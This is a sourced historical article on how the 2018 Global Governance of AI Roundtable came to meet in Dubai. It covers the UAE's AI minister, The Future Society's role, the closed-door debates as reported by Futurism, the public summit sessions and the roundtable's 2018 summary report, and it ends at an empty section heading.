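# How the Global Governance of AI Roundtable Began at the World Government Summit in Dubai

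## The UAE's minister for AI and the World Government Summit

The Global Governance of AI Roundtable (GGAR) is a meeting where experts discuss how governments should handle artificial intelligence. It first met in Dubai, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), on 10 February 2018, the day before that year's World Government Summit opened. Omar Sultan Al Olama, the UAE's Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, convened it with help from a think tank, The Future Society.

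The meeting went by several names at first. Emirati ministers announced a "Global A.I. Governance Forum" in January. The official programme, the World Government Summit's *Shaping Future Governments* (2018), lists it as a "Global A.I. Governance Workshop" on "Day 00", and the organisers' announcement, The Future Society's *UAE Hosts World's First International Forum on Global Governance of AI* (2018), uses both "roundtable" and "forum". AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and norms that steer how people develop and use AI. Emirati officials have taken the term broadly. The UAE Government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*, which came after the first roundtable and has a foreword by Al Olama, covers data management, ethics, cybersecurity, legislation and "global risks from AI" in its governance chapter.

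The UAE appointed its first AI minister and launched its first AI strategy in the same week of October 2017, four months before the roundtable. The minister was already helping to run the summit when appointed.

### One week in October 2017

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the UAE and ruler of Dubai, launched the UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence on Monday 16 October 2017. The launch date comes from a news report published the next day, Al Bawaba's *After Flying Cars and Robocops* (2017). The official text, the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *His Highness Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid launches UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), is dated 18 October, presumably the day the ministry posted it.

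The strategy was mainly a plan for faster and cheaper public services. The UAE had begun putting services online about 16 years earlier and had moved to what it called Smart Government in 2013. Sheikh Mohammed presented AI as "the new wave" after that. The ministry estimated that less paperwork and simpler transactions could save 50%, but it did not show where the figure came from. The strategy was part of a longer plan, UAE Centennial 2071, which aims to make the UAE the best country in the world by that year.

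The UAE Government's *UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* lists nine sectors and gives each a practical purpose:

- transport: fewer accidents and lower operating costs
- health: less chronic and dangerous disease
- space: more accurate experiments and fewer costly mistakes
- renewable energy: management of facilities
- water: studies of new sources
- technology: higher productivity
- education: lower costs and a greater desire to learn
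- environment: more planting of forests
- traffic: fewer accidents and jams

The foreign ministry's version has eight sectors, including agriculture and "smart consumption", which are missing from the more commonly cited list of nine.

Governance was a small part of this. Sheikh Mohammed wanted the country to become a hub for AI legislation as well as AI techniques, and the last of the strategy's five themes included a law on the safe use of AI. The foreign ministry also mentioned a legal framework for people and machines working together. These were domestic plans, and neither official text contains anything about bringing other governments to Dubai to discuss common rules.

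The cabinet reshuffle came three days after the launch. Sheikh Mohammed announced it on Twitter on 19 October, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Minister for AI appointed in the UAE*. Al Olama, aged 27, became Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, and reports at the time described him as the first minister in the world to hold such an office. The new cabinet had 31 members, six of them newcomers, as Salama reported in *Mohammad Bin Rashid reveals reshuffled UAE Cabinet*.

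Sheikh Mohammed gave two reasons for the post, both about national standing. He wanted the UAE to be "the world's most prepared country for artificial intelligence", and he wanted it to be among the most advanced countries in what he called "the next major revolution of our times". In the same round of announcements, he also gave another minister charge of "advanced skills" and predicted that technology would make half of existing jobs redundant within ten years.

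Some accounts date the appointment to 20 October, most likely because of a dateline. *UAE gets minister for 'Artificial Intelligence'* (Chan, 2017) carries a text from WAM, the state news agency, that is datelined 20 October, but in the body Sheikh Mohammed announces the cabinet "on Thursday", which was 19 October. Salama's report also reproduces WAM tweets of 19 October about the new cabinet. The ministers took their oaths on 31 October, as Dubai Protocol's *Ministers sworn in before Mohammed bin Rashid and Mohammed bin Zayed* (2017) confirms.

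The minister's duties are harder to establish. An old official biography, INSEAD's *H.E. Omar Sultan Al Olama*, describes them in one line as improving government performance by investing in AI tools and applying them in various sectors. Al Olama later wrote, in the foreword to the 2031 strategy, of "a new remit without pre-existing boundaries and constraints". He had given a fuller account shortly before the 2018 summit, in an interview that Johnson (2018) published as *How the UAE's New Minister of AI Views the Future Of Tech*. He was to build up local talent, attract more from abroad, and spread AI through the government. He was also expected to stimulate the global discussion of AI and specify which indicators governments should watch to avert catastrophe. A roundtable on global AI governance fits these last duties, but they rest on the minister's own description, given months into the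 job, and nothing like them appears in the October announcements.

### A summit run from the Prime Minister's Office

The World Governments Summit, as it is now called, says it was founded in 2013 under Sheikh Mohammed's leadership. He was still its patron in 2018, when its officers were ministers in his cabinet: Mohammed Al Gergawi, Minister of Cabinet Affairs and the Future, was chairman; Ohoud Al Roumi, Minister of State for Happiness and Wellbeing, was vice-chair; and Al Olama was managing director. The World Economic Forum's profile of Al Olama places the summit inside the Prime Minister's Office at the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs. The event therefore belonged to the Emirati government, although the sustainable-development institute IISD noted that its partners included the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

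The sixth summit ran from 11 to 13 February 2018. Al Gergawi presented the plans in January, and MENA Herald's *All you need to know about the World Government Summit 2018* (2018) gave forecasts of 4,000 participants from 140 countries, representatives of 16 international organisations, and more than 130 speakers in 120 sessions. On the closing day, Gulf News' *The World Government Summit 2018 in Dubai comes to an end* (2018) still described the 4,000 delegates as "expected". Khaleej Times' *World Government Summit to host global leaders* (2018) gives the dates as 10 to 13 February, which fits if the Saturday of preliminary meetings, including the roundtable, is counted.

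AI had come up at the summit before it had a forum of its own. On 13 February 2017 Al Gergawi interviewed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, on stage. Musk told the audience that researchers can become so absorbed in their work that they lose sight of its consequences, and that public safety required governments to "keep a close eye on AI". The World Government Summit's *Elon Musk warns global governments about the future* (2017) also records a prediction that automation would cause mass unemployment and leave governments no choice but a universal basic income. (Musk was in Dubai partly to sell cars; Tesla opened online orders in the UAE at the same summit.)

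WAM returned to this warning a year later, in an item of 7 February 2018 about the coming AI forum. The item, which survives in TradeArabia's *World Government Summit to host AI forum* (2018), quotes Musk on researchers getting "carried away", adds the physicist Stephen Hawking's fear that AI might replace humans, and then presents job losses as the most immediate threat. Only after that does it introduce the UAE's new minister and the country's nine-sector strategy. This order suggests that the government was responding to warnings like Musk's, but WAM was publicising the forum three days before it met, and it offered no evidence that his remarks had led anyone to plan it. The remarks do show that the summit's chairman had discussed government oversight of AI in public a year earlier.

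Al Olama was less worried about AI than Musk. Hours after taking the oath, he told an audience in Abu Dhabi that existing AI was "very narrow" and that the dangers Hawking feared were a long way off, according to The National's *Artificial intelligence can help humanity, UAE's new minister says*. Yet the guests he advertised for February included Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher best known for writing about the risks of superintelligent machines, and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds research on those risks.

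### The minister and the venue

Al Olama worked on the summit before he worked on AI policy. He had been on its executive committee since 2014 (TahawulTech, 2017). By the time he joined the cabinet, he was also its managing director, and he had been deputy director of the Future Department in the Prime Minister's Office for just over a year. *Who are the new faces in the UAE Cabinet?* (Chan, 2017) published WAM's résumés of the new ministers, which listed the summit first among his former jobs. Sheikh Mohammed also named the summit first when he announced the appointment, introducing Al Olama as the man who had "led the World Government Summit and the UAE AI Strategy".

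He kept the summit job after becoming a minister. The 2018 programme lists him under both titles for "Can we govern A.I.?", a session on 12 February in which he was to question Sebastian Thrun, the head of the online education company Udacity. The UAE Cabinet's *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama* now lists him as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications, Director General of the Prime Minister's Office and Vice Chair of the summit, among other posts.

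The new minister needed a room, an invitation list and a reason for busy people to fly to Dubai, and the summit he already helped to manage supplied all three. The programme partly supports this, since the main summit had a series of sessions on AI and government on 12 and 13 February, with Thrun, Bostrom and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Daniela Rus among the speakers. A meeting on the Saturday could draw on experts who were due in the city anyway.

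That is an inference, because none of these announcements gives Al Olama's summit post as the reason the roundtable met in Dubai. The roundtable may instead have met there because the UAE had an AI minister. Al Gergawi described the biggest change to the 2018 summit as its conversion into an umbrella for five forums, on global policy, Arab youth, AI governance, space settlement and climate change. Several of these had a minister with a matching portfolio. The climate minister spoke for the climate forum, the youth minister for the youth forum, and Sarah Al Amiri, whom Sheikh Mohammed had put in charge of advanced sciences on the same day that he appointed Al Olama, for the space forum. An AI minister would therefore probably have had an AI forum no matter who managed the summit. The two explanations are compatible, and both can be traced to Sheikh Mohammed, who created the AI post, was patron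 of the summit and ruled the host city.

In January, Al Olama, the summit's managing director, came closest to stating a reason for the forum. He said it would "reinforce the UAE's leadership in this area", especially now that the country had appointed the world's first AI minister. He also spoke of workshops to draw up regulatory frameworks and a road map for governments. In the same announcement, Al Gergawi, the summit's chairman, described a somewhat different purpose, emphasizing "the threat of robots taking over human jobs" and how to prepare for it.

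Official statements like these are good evidence of dates, titles and a government's declared purposes, but poor evidence of its private motives. Al Olama openly stated prestige as a motive, but a press release cannot show how much it weighed against a real wish for common rules. A January announcement also cannot show what a February meeting achieved. The number of participants is uncertain too. Al Olama forecast 100, The Future Society afterwards reported "almost 100", and the UAE Government's 2031 strategy gave "over 100".

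## The Future Society's role and the stated aims

The Future Society issued a press release on 11 February 2018, the day after the roundtable. Though short and celebratory, it is the organisers' earliest account of the meeting and the best source for what they wanted from it.

### A young think tank with a Harvard address

Nicolas Miailhe founded The Future Society in 2014 and first ran it from inside the Harvard Kennedy School, the university's public policy school, as he recalls in AI Commons' *Nicolas Miailhe*. It later became an independent non-profit, according to InfluenceWatch's *The Future Society*. The non-profit database Cause IQ lists 2016 as the year it was legally formed. It has 501(c)(3) status, the American tax designation for charities.

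By the time of the Dubai meeting, The Future Society was a separate legal body, although it still described itself as based at the Kennedy School and named the school in the first paragraph of the release. The release describes no role for Harvard in the roundtable, though a reader could easily have mistaken the event for a Harvard project.

The AI Initiative was the think tank's programme on AI policy. Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes were among its founders in 2015. It gathered students, researchers, alumni, and business executives who wanted to understand how AI would affect their companies and society, according to The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* (2018). In February 2018, Miailhe was president of The Future Society and Hodes was director of the AI Initiative.

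Nicolas Economou, the third person quoted in the release, was chief executive of H5, a Silicon Valley company that had built AI systems for legal work for nearly 20 years. He chaired the roundtable's committee on AI in the law. He also had close ties to The Future Society. H5 was a partner in the think tank's online debate on AI, and an undated note he signed with Miailhe and Hodes lists him as one of its directors. The release quotes no one outside this circle and no one from the Emirati government.

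### Who convened the roundtable

The Future Society described its role in several ways in a single release. The headline lists the UAE as the host. Just below, the think tank is "honored to help convene" an event led by the minister. In the first paragraph the AI Initiative "was invited to contribute", and in the second the UAE and the AI Initiative organise the roundtable together. These descriptions are consistent if it was the minister's event and the think tank helped run it.

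Later accounts give the think tank a larger role. The Future Society's *A Global Civic Debate on Governing the Rise of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2018) describes the roundtable as a yearly event that the think tank was developing "in partnership with" the UAE government. The think tank's undated profile on Idealist, a website for non-profit jobs, lists the 2018 and 2019 roundtables among the forums it organised. WAM's notice of 7 February, republished by TradeArabia, had not mentioned the think tank. The modest wording of February 2018 is probably the closest to the truth, since The Future Society had every reason to claim a larger role.

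Hodes had ties to both organisers, which makes their roles harder to separate. *Cyrus Hodes* (2018), a biography from September of that year, describes him as an adviser to the UAE's AI minister, overseeing work on the international governance of AI, and as a former manager of the AI Initiative. He kept a tie to the think tank, since the note he signed with Economou and Miailhe lists him as a senior adviser there as well as the minister's adviser. A later biography, Stanford HAI's *Cyrus Hodes*, says he convened the roundtable for two years as the minister's adviser. If those years were 2018 and 2019, he may already have been advising Al Olama when he praised the minister's "visionary leadership" in the release. None of these texts gives a starting date, however, so he may equally have taken the post after the first meeting went well.

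None of the sources explains who first proposed the roundtable. "Invited" suggests that the minister's side approached the think tank, but someone at the think tank could have pitched the idea first and then been invited. The two sides were at least potential contacts by January 2018, when Hodes told The Innovator that the UAE was among the governments due to receive the results of the online debate, but he did not mention a meeting in Dubai.

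There is no public account of who paid for the roundtable. The Future Society is unlikely to have done so, based on its American tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Future Society Inc*. Its income was $53,827 in 2017, all from contributions, and $167,015 in 2018. Flying in experts from more than 20 countries would have used up a good part of either sum. The UAE probably paid most of the cost, though participants or their employers may have paid for some of the travel.

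The filings also show service revenue of $70,615 in 2018 and $313,199 in 2019, after none in 2017. This would fit a paid contract for the two roundtables, but the summary figures don't include the payers' names, and the think tank was offering advice and education programmes to other clients in those years.

### What the organisers wanted

The Future Society said that the UAE and the AI Initiative jointly wanted to help produce "dynamic policy recommendations" and to create a roadmap that nations around the world would eventually adopt. The release does not explain "dynamic", which may have meant that the recommendations could change with the technology, since the think tank argued later that year that AI governance had to be agile.

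Economou added that the roundtable had started a dialogue on the global norms and ethical principles that should govern AI. Hodes thought the event could be a model for the international governance of technologies in general. Both men were speaking after the event, so their remarks are weaker evidence of its original aims. The evidence that a roadmap was one of those aims is stronger, because Al Olama had already spoken of one in January.

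A single day was long enough for experts to begin a dialogue, suggest recommendations for somebody to write up later, and even sketch a roadmap. Governments would then have to choose to follow that roadmap. The Future Society named no government that had promised to do so, and it did not claim that the officials in the room had the authority to commit their countries to anything. Hodes's hope that the meeting would become a model depended even more on outsiders, because somebody else would have to copy it. Dialogue was the only aim that the day could meet in full, and it was still central when *Takeaways from the World Government Summit 2019* (Havrda, 2019) described the second roundtable a year later.

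WAM's notice gave a different aim for the forum, "to forecast the future of government work", which could mean how governments operate or the jobs left in them. WAM cited an estimate from a McKinsey report that half of today's workplace activities could be automated by 2055, but also a Gartner forecast that within three years AI would create 500,000 more jobs than it displaced. WAM did not mention recommendations, ethical principles or a roadmap for other countries.

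The two texts overlap in one place. WAM quoted Al Olama as saying that governments and private companies needed to come together for a "meaningful dialogue" about a future with intelligent machines, which is close to what Economou described afterwards. The texts probably differ otherwise because they had different audiences. WAM was publicising a summit to general readers, many of whom would have worried about work, while The Future Society was addressing people who already followed AI policy. The UAE Government later acknowledged the larger purpose in its 2031 strategy, which listed "championing good governance" among the parts of its AI plans that it had announced at the February 2018 summit.

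### Collective intelligence and the Global Civic Debate

Miailhe said the roundtable had used "pioneering collective intelligence methodologies and cognitive tools" to produce new knowledge, but he did not describe them. The best guide to what he meant is the Global Civic Debate, an online consultation on AI governance that The Future Society was running at the same time.

The debate opened in September 2017. IEEE CIS's *Part 1* (2017), the announcement of its first webinar, described a six-month campaign, but the debate lasted seven months. It was still running when the experts met in Dubai. Bluenove, a French company, supplied the platform and the method. CarolineJ, who had joined the think tank a few weeks earlier, explained how the debate worked in *Global online debate on the governance of AI* (2018). The platform resembled an online forum, with six themes that included AI safety, the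 relationship between people and machines, and a framework for governance. Participants began with open questions and moved on to more detailed ones. Instant translation let them answer people who wrote in other languages.

Hodes told The Innovator that community managers kept the debate going, while "insight harvesters" and synthesisers worked through what people wrote. The team published regular summaries and planned a final report for governments. In this form of collective intelligence, many people contribute and a small staff decides what to conclude from their contributions.

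By the end of the debate, The Future Society counted 2,200 participants, 21 events and contributions in five languages. It advertised more than 3,300 contributions, roughly the sum of 1,291 written proposals and 2,074 votes. Only 702 people wrote anything. In January, Hodes had reported just over 400 participants and almost 2,500 contributions. If he was counting in the same way, the debate gained some 1,800 participants after January but fewer than 900 contributions, perhaps because the final count of participants included people who attended events and never posted.

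CarolineJ had advertised the debate on LessWrong, a forum whose members take a strong interest in AI risk. Ben Pace replied that AI strategy goes wrong unless it rests on a technical understanding of the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. This was a fair doubt about the method, since an open consultation cannot guarantee such understanding. Kaj Sotala disagreed. He argued that nobody yet knew how the alignment problem should inform policy, while the question of whose values to build into AI, on which laypeople have as much standing as engineers, was becoming urgent.

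Hodes defended the debate in similar terms, saying that non-experts also had something to add. The Dubai meeting, by contrast, was a one-day, invitation-only event for people the organisers called some of the world's foremost thinkers on AI. The staff could still have collected and condensed their views in much the same way, but the meeting lacked the wide public participation that gave the online debate its name.

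### Was it the world's first?

The headline of the press release calls the roundtable the "World's First International Forum on Global Governance of AI". Taken literally, this is hard to defend. Eight months earlier, from 7 to 9 June 2017, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, had held the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva with the XPRIZE Foundation, a non-profit that runs innovation prizes. More than 500 people attended, according to ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Report* (2017), and twenty UN agencies were partners. (The hosts made a claim to priority of their own, as the first event to launch an "inclusive global dialogue" on how AI could benefit humanity.)

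Governance was on the agenda in Geneva. The programme, ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), includes a session on a roadmap for governments, industry and civil society, and another on an ethical framework and code of conduct for AI. Both resemble the roadmap and ethical principles the Dubai organisers had spoken of in February. Robert Kirkpatrick, director of Global Pulse, the UN's data innovation programme, foresaw international "soft law" and possibly a convention on AI. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, doubted that any fixed set of rules could keep up with the technology. A consultant from the Smart Dubai Office spoke in the session on smart cities, so the Emirati side had some knowledge of the event.

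The Future Society also knew that others were already working on AI governance. In the January interview, Hodes said his team had recently presented findings from the online debate at leading AI conferences, including ones at the UN in Geneva and the OECD in Paris.

A narrower version of the claim could stand. The Dubai roundtable may well have been the first international meeting that a national government convened specifically to discuss the global governance of AI. A UN agency and a private foundation organised the Geneva summit, which was mainly about using AI to meet the UN's development goals. Most of its 16 working groups dealt with matters such as hunger, education, health and disaster relief. Evanoff, in *The Inaugural AI for Good Global Summit Is a Milestone*, welcomed it as a chance to discuss how the world should govern AI, but complained that the agenda put too much weight on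 benefits and too little on risks. The Future Society did not make this narrower claim, however, and the release does not compare the roundtable with any earlier event.

*Governing the Ascent of Artificial Intelligence*, Diplomatic Courier's summary of a talk Economou gave that spring, lists the roundtable as one of several "emerging endeavors" in a field where international cooperation was still insufficient. The others were an ethics initiative by the engineers' association IEEE, President Macron's proposal for an AI counterpart to the UN's climate panel, and new think tanks such as The Future Society.

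## What reporters saw on 10 February 2018

The roundtable took place behind closed doors. The only news outlet inside was Futurism, a science and technology website, which said it had "exclusive access". It published two short articles, one that day and one the next, judging by their use of "today" and "yesterday". They appear to be the only press reports from inside the room, and they include some of the disagreements, which the press release does not.

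### One outlet in a closed room

On 10 February Futurism called the meeting "secretive", which is too strong. Emirati ministers had announced it in January, and The Future Society publicised it on 11 February. Closed sessions were also normal at the World Government Summit, whose programme includes a closed OECD meeting on the same Saturday and a closed round table with the International Monetary Fund on the Sunday. The AI workshop probably ran from nine to five, since the programme has a slot of that length and The Future Society called the forum "day-long".

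The closed doors affected who could be quoted. Futurism later added a note to its 11 February article that the event was closed and all quotations from it were non-attributable, presumably because somebody had complained. The article still attributes remarks to Al Olama and two other people by name. The 10 February article calls its speakers only "one panelist" or "another", so readers can't tell whether the person who praised AI ministers was an independent scientist or worked for such a minister.

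Futurism also had ties to the summit. Its chief executive, Alex Klokus, moderated nearly all of the public AI sessions on 12 and 13 February, according to the summit's programme, and his colleague Jolene Creighton moderated sessions on Indian technology and on wellbeing. Neither article mentions this. Journalists from CNN, CNBC and TIME also moderated sessions, so this was ordinary for the summit, but none of those outlets had exclusive access to the AI meeting. It is unclear whether Futurism was also an official media partner.

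These ties are a reason to discount the articles' praise, such as the description of the guests as some of "the most powerful and influential minds in the world". They give less reason to doubt the admission that the day ended with "few clear answers", because that admission did not help the hosts.

### Who was there

Futurism listed officials from Italy, France, Estonia, Canada, Russia, Singapore, Australia and the UAE, but did not give their ranks. The engineers' association IEEE, the OECD and the United Nations sent representatives. Managers came from IBM Watson, Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon AI, OpenAI, the smart-home company Nest and the self-driving car start-up Drive.ai. The researchers included Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Anima Anandkumar of Amazon. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder whom Al Olama had advertised as a guest, also attended. Futurism did not mention Nick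 Bostrom, the other guest known for his concern about superintelligence, so he may have attended only the main summit.

All the companies on the list were American, but the governments listed did not include the United States or China. Futurism ended the list with "goes on and on", so American and Chinese officials may have attended. If they didn't, a roadmap for all nations would have lacked the two countries whose consent mattered most.

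Futurism wrote of "more than 50" leading experts, while The Future Society reported almost 100 participants from over 20 countries. Both could be right, since "more than 50" doesn't rule out 95. Futurism may have left out officials, staff and observers, or its reporter may have had only a rough number on the day. The organisers had a reason to round up, since Al Olama had forecast 100, but they also knew whom they had invited, so their figure is probably more accurate. Neither figure came with a list of names.

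### The minister's opening

"This day is going to change history," Al Olama cheerfully told the room, according to Futurism, explaining that great things happen when people of such diverse backgrounds meet. He then became more sober. He said that the last time the world had faced a threat of this consequence, the result was the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and that this time the stakes were higher.

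Futurism paraphrased Al Olama's comparison to the Manhattan Project, so his exact words are unknown. The comparison is odd for a meeting about shared rules, because the Manhattan Project was a secret wartime race to build a weapon before Germany did, and attempts to put atomic energy under international control came only afterwards. The remark was also much darker than his public comments in October, when he said the gravest dangers were a long way off. He may have changed his mind or adjusted his tone for an audience that included Russell and Tallinn.

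Others in the room sounded just as urgent. John C. Havens, who ran IEEE's initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems, said during a break that he did not mean to be gloomy, "but it has to happen now". Futurism described a general belief that without action now "we will lose everything". Its reporter admitted to moments of despair, particularly when participants discussed whether humans could ever take power back from a truly sentient AI.

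That may have been only part of the day. In The Future Society's release, Nicolas Miailhe recalled debates on the practical use of AI in transport, healthcare, energy, finance and the legal system. Futurism's articles covered none of these debates in detail. The roundtable also had at least one committee, on AI in the law, which suggests that participants split into groups for part of the time. If so, a single reporter would have missed some of the discussion. The reporter may also have focused on sentient machines because they were easier to write about than a subject like energy.

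### AI ministers, money and open access

The panelists in Futurism's article of 10 February agreed that governments were too slow. One said governments needed to move faster, and another said they had to understand that "today is the slowest day of the rest of their life".

The conversation then turned to how officials could speed up the adoption of AI, which is a different problem from regulating it. A government that adopts AI faster may fall further behind in regulating it. The article doesn't distinguish the two problems, and perhaps the speakers didn't either. Much of the disagreement that followed is easier to understand if they are treated separately.

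One panelist proposed that every government should have a minister of AI "like Dubai does", though the post belongs to the UAE's federal government. Others called this a slippery slope, asking why DNA shouldn't have a minister too if AI deserved one. They wanted measures that were "more granular and less grandiose". The slippery slope is a weak objection, as governments often create ministries for some subjects without creating them for everything. A better objection would have been that AI in medicine mostly raises questions for health regulators and AI in cars for transport regulators, who already know their fields. A defender of AI ministers could answer that somebody has to coordinate all these regulators. Futurism did not report anyone making these last two arguments.

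Another suggestion was to fund faster progress, since governments have long used money to encourage innovation. Some panelists feared that this would weaken government oversight, the problem they had come to solve. One asked whether it was acceptable for government to lag behind industry in innovation, "especially because AI poses so many risks". Those risks are a reason for government to keep up, because officials who lag far behind may not understand what they are supposed to regulate. They are also a reason not to pay companies to go faster, because that will give officials even more to catch up with.

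Someone then proposed total open access, which would put everyone on equal terms and remove the worry about falling behind. The reply was that full openness would also give access to people who meant harm. Futurism did not report what would be made open. This matters because a published paper is usually less useful to a criminal than a finished system that anyone can download and run.

The panel's compromise was that governments should pay only for specific tasks and open up only specific things. Somebody would then have to choose them, and the article gives "the AI minister" as the most intuitive answer. It is not clear whether the panel or the writer reached this conclusion. Either way, it returns to the proposal that several panelists had just rejected, and it was convenient for a meeting hosted by the world's first AI minister.

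### Whether governments could ban AI research

The participants also discussed banning some kinds of AI research. According to Futurism, they agreed that history had shown this to be impossible, because research that governments ban or over-regulate moves to "back alleys and hidden rooms".

History doesn't show so clearly that prohibitions fail. The Soviet Union did run a secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. But many countries ban human cloning, and nobody is known to have done it. The reported unanimity is also a little suspicious. Russell was then campaigning for a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons, and three months earlier had appeared in *Slaughterbots*, a short film made for that campaign. He could consistently have supported a ban on a weapon and opposed one on research, but it would be surprising if he had accepted without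 qualification that prohibitions don't work.

With bans ruled out, the attendees wanted governments to offer incentives for research in the areas with the most benefit and least risk to humanity. They also wanted governments to invest heavily in AI research and development, so that they could keep pace with companies and better anticipate and prevent problems. The incentives resemble the selective funding in Futurism's other article. This similarity mildly supports both accounts, though they come from the same outlet. The proposal for government investment addresses the panelist's earlier question about whether government could safely lag.

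This approach has two difficulties, and Futurism did not report a discussion of either. First, a government that foresaw a problem would still need some power to stop it, and the group had just decided that the most direct power was useless. Second, each country could follow both parts of the approach without agreeing with any other, although the organisers had set out to produce a roadmap for all of them together. If every government invested heavily to keep up, they could easily end up racing.

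Futurism reported that solutions had been "elusive", but expressed hope that a report compiling the day's findings would lead to more concrete steps. Attendees were nevertheless mostly positive. One said the field was small despite the rapid growth in papers and start-ups. "We see the same faces at all these conferences," the attendee said, and thought this meant there was still a chance to find solutions. The familiar faces may also have reflected whom the organisers chose to invite.

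### What participants said afterwards

Few participants seem to have published their own accounts. Cyrus Hodes told Futurism that the gathering was "much needed" and would help the world embrace AI while preparing for its downsides, but he was one of the organisers. Nicolas Economou, who chaired the law committee, spoke about it more than anyone. He went over some of the key points on a robotics podcast that May, according to Vaziri's (2018) introduction to the episode, *AI and the Law with Nicolas Economou*. The introduction gives the roundtable's subject as the "societal implications of AI" but doesn't list the points.

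Economou, who chaired one of the committees, was much calmer about AI than Futurism's description of the room would suggest. His talk at the spring meetings of the IMF and the World Bank gives a better idea of his views, though he did not present them as conclusions from Dubai. According to Diplomatic Courier's summary, he thought AI was unlikely to reach a human level of cognition any time soon. He also thought that much of what people had learned from three thousand years of governing human intelligence, through laws, codes of practice and international agreements, could apply to machines. He believed there was "still time" to establish global norms, as long as they could adapt to different cultures.

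### The public sessions of 12 and 13 February

The main summit had its own AI sessions, which are easy to confuse with the roundtable because some of the same people took part. Russell and Anandkumar attended both. Carol Reiley, the president of Drive.ai, may have as well, since her company had sent a manager on the Saturday. The public sessions were talks and panels in front of an audience, and the speakers' remarks are on the record under their names.

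On 12 February, Al Olama interviewed Sebastian Thrun in a session called "Can we govern A.I.?", the title closest to the roundtable's subject. According to Zawya's *Artificial Intelligence can be a driver of job growth* (2018), a press release from the summit, Thrun mainly suggested education, so that people would know that the world would be different and that they could help to make it better. This is reasonable advice, but it hardly addresses whether AI can be governed.

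Klokus's panel that day was on why governments should invest in robotics and AI. Reiley said that countries needed to move quickly and put time and money into innovators. Anandkumar said that policy makers "must globalize and democratize" AI. These remarks resemble the arguments for incentives and open access at the closed meeting. Many people in the field held such views, so we can't tell from them who the unnamed speakers were, but the resemblance makes it more believable that Futurism reported the arguments fairly.

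The other speakers differed on how much governments should do. According to TradeArabia's *AI's opportunities, limitations in focus at summit* (2018), Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the magazine *Wired*, thought governments should be slow to regulate and should welcome the new jobs. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, talked about the steps governments would have to take to confine superintelligent systems safely. Russell spoke about smart cities but also warned of overconfidence in models and objectives, and of "progressive enfeeblement", presumably the danger that people who leave more and more to machines lose the ability to manage without them.

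Bostrom spoke on the last day and disagreed with the closed meeting's urgency more directly than anyone else. He believed that superintelligence was coming and could wipe out humanity, and that "we might only get one shot at getting it right". But he said it was "still too early really for governments to get involved in a big way", according to Zawya's *The future of superintelligence is far from clear, says futurist* (2018). For now, he said, they could regulate driverless cars, address medical data privacy, and fund more basic research on controlling superintelligence. Havens had wanted action at once, but the two men may have had different technology in mind. Havens worked on ethical standards for systems engineers were already building, while Bostrom was talking about machines that did not yet exist.

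The local press covered the public sessions. The National's round-up of the week, *Governments must control the rise of artificial intelligence, experts say*, quotes Thrun, Reiley and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, mostly on what AI would soon be able to do, but doesn't mention the roundtable.

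## The 2018 report and the revised aims of 2019

Before the second roundtable in February 2019, the organisers produced the report that Futurism had hoped for, titled "Summary Report - Dubai Global Governance of AI Roundtable". The full text is now hard to find, but the organisers included an extract in their briefing pack for that meeting. Juárez Mojica (2019), a commissioner at Mexico's telecommunications regulator, attached the pack to his trip report to colleagues.

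The extract lists four "key insights" and five subjects for further study. Most of it is written in sentence fragments, so readers have to guess at some of the meaning.

### Four findings

The first finding describes how to build a system of AI governance in four layers. The top layer is central values, namely that human beings are equal in fundamental rights, dignity and freedom to flourish. The next layers are general ethical principles, then public policy such as norms and legislation, and finally standards, codes of practice and technical controls. For example (this one is not in the extract), a hospital might want software to decide which patients to treat first. The value is equality, and a principle might be that the software must not serve some groups worse than others. A law could then make the hospital liable for discrimination, and a technical standard could specify how engineers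 should compare error rates between groups.

The organisers proposed the layers to account for "the changing nature of values". The extract doesn't explain how this would work, but presumably a country could rewrite a technical standard every year without reopening the question of human dignity. Countries could also agree on the top layer and differ lower down, which would suit organisers who wanted "culturally adaptable" norms. But the extract doesn't answer the hardest questions, which are about the top layer: how many values should the whole world uphold, which ones, and who has the legitimacy to make rules based on them?

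The second finding is that some human agency is essential in AI systems, though the amount will vary with the type of system and over time. This is sensible but hard to apply, because a doctor who checks a diagnosis and a clerk who approves hundreds of automated decisions an hour are both "in the picture", in the extract's words, and the extract gives no threshold for telling them apart.

The third finding is that experts should report how well AI works in terms non-technical people can understand, and that governments should judge its impact by citizens' well-being as well as by gross domestic product (GDP). An AI system could raise GDP, for instance, by helping a company sell more, even if it made its users miserable. The extract doesn't include a specific measure of well-being.

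The last finding is a set of practical tools:

- Regulatory sandboxes let companies try out a new technology on a limited scale while a regulator watches, often with some of the usual rules relaxed.
- Data exchanges are systems for sharing data under agreed conditions. The organisers wanted them to give people control over their own data and give AI developers larger and more varied pools of it. The extract adds "the case of Digital Identity", probably as an example.
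- Government-sponsored evaluations are publicly funded tests of AI systems, meant to be scientifically sound.
- AI-enhanced government services would make it easier for citizens to get information.

A single government could start on any of these tools without waiting for other countries. This makes them the most useful part of the extract, but it also means they are not yet global governance.

The extract conveys none of the despair Futurism described in the room, and it does not mention AI ministers or bans on research. The reporter may have picked out the most dramatic exchanges, or the organisers may have left them out of the report.

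### Open questions instead of a roadmap

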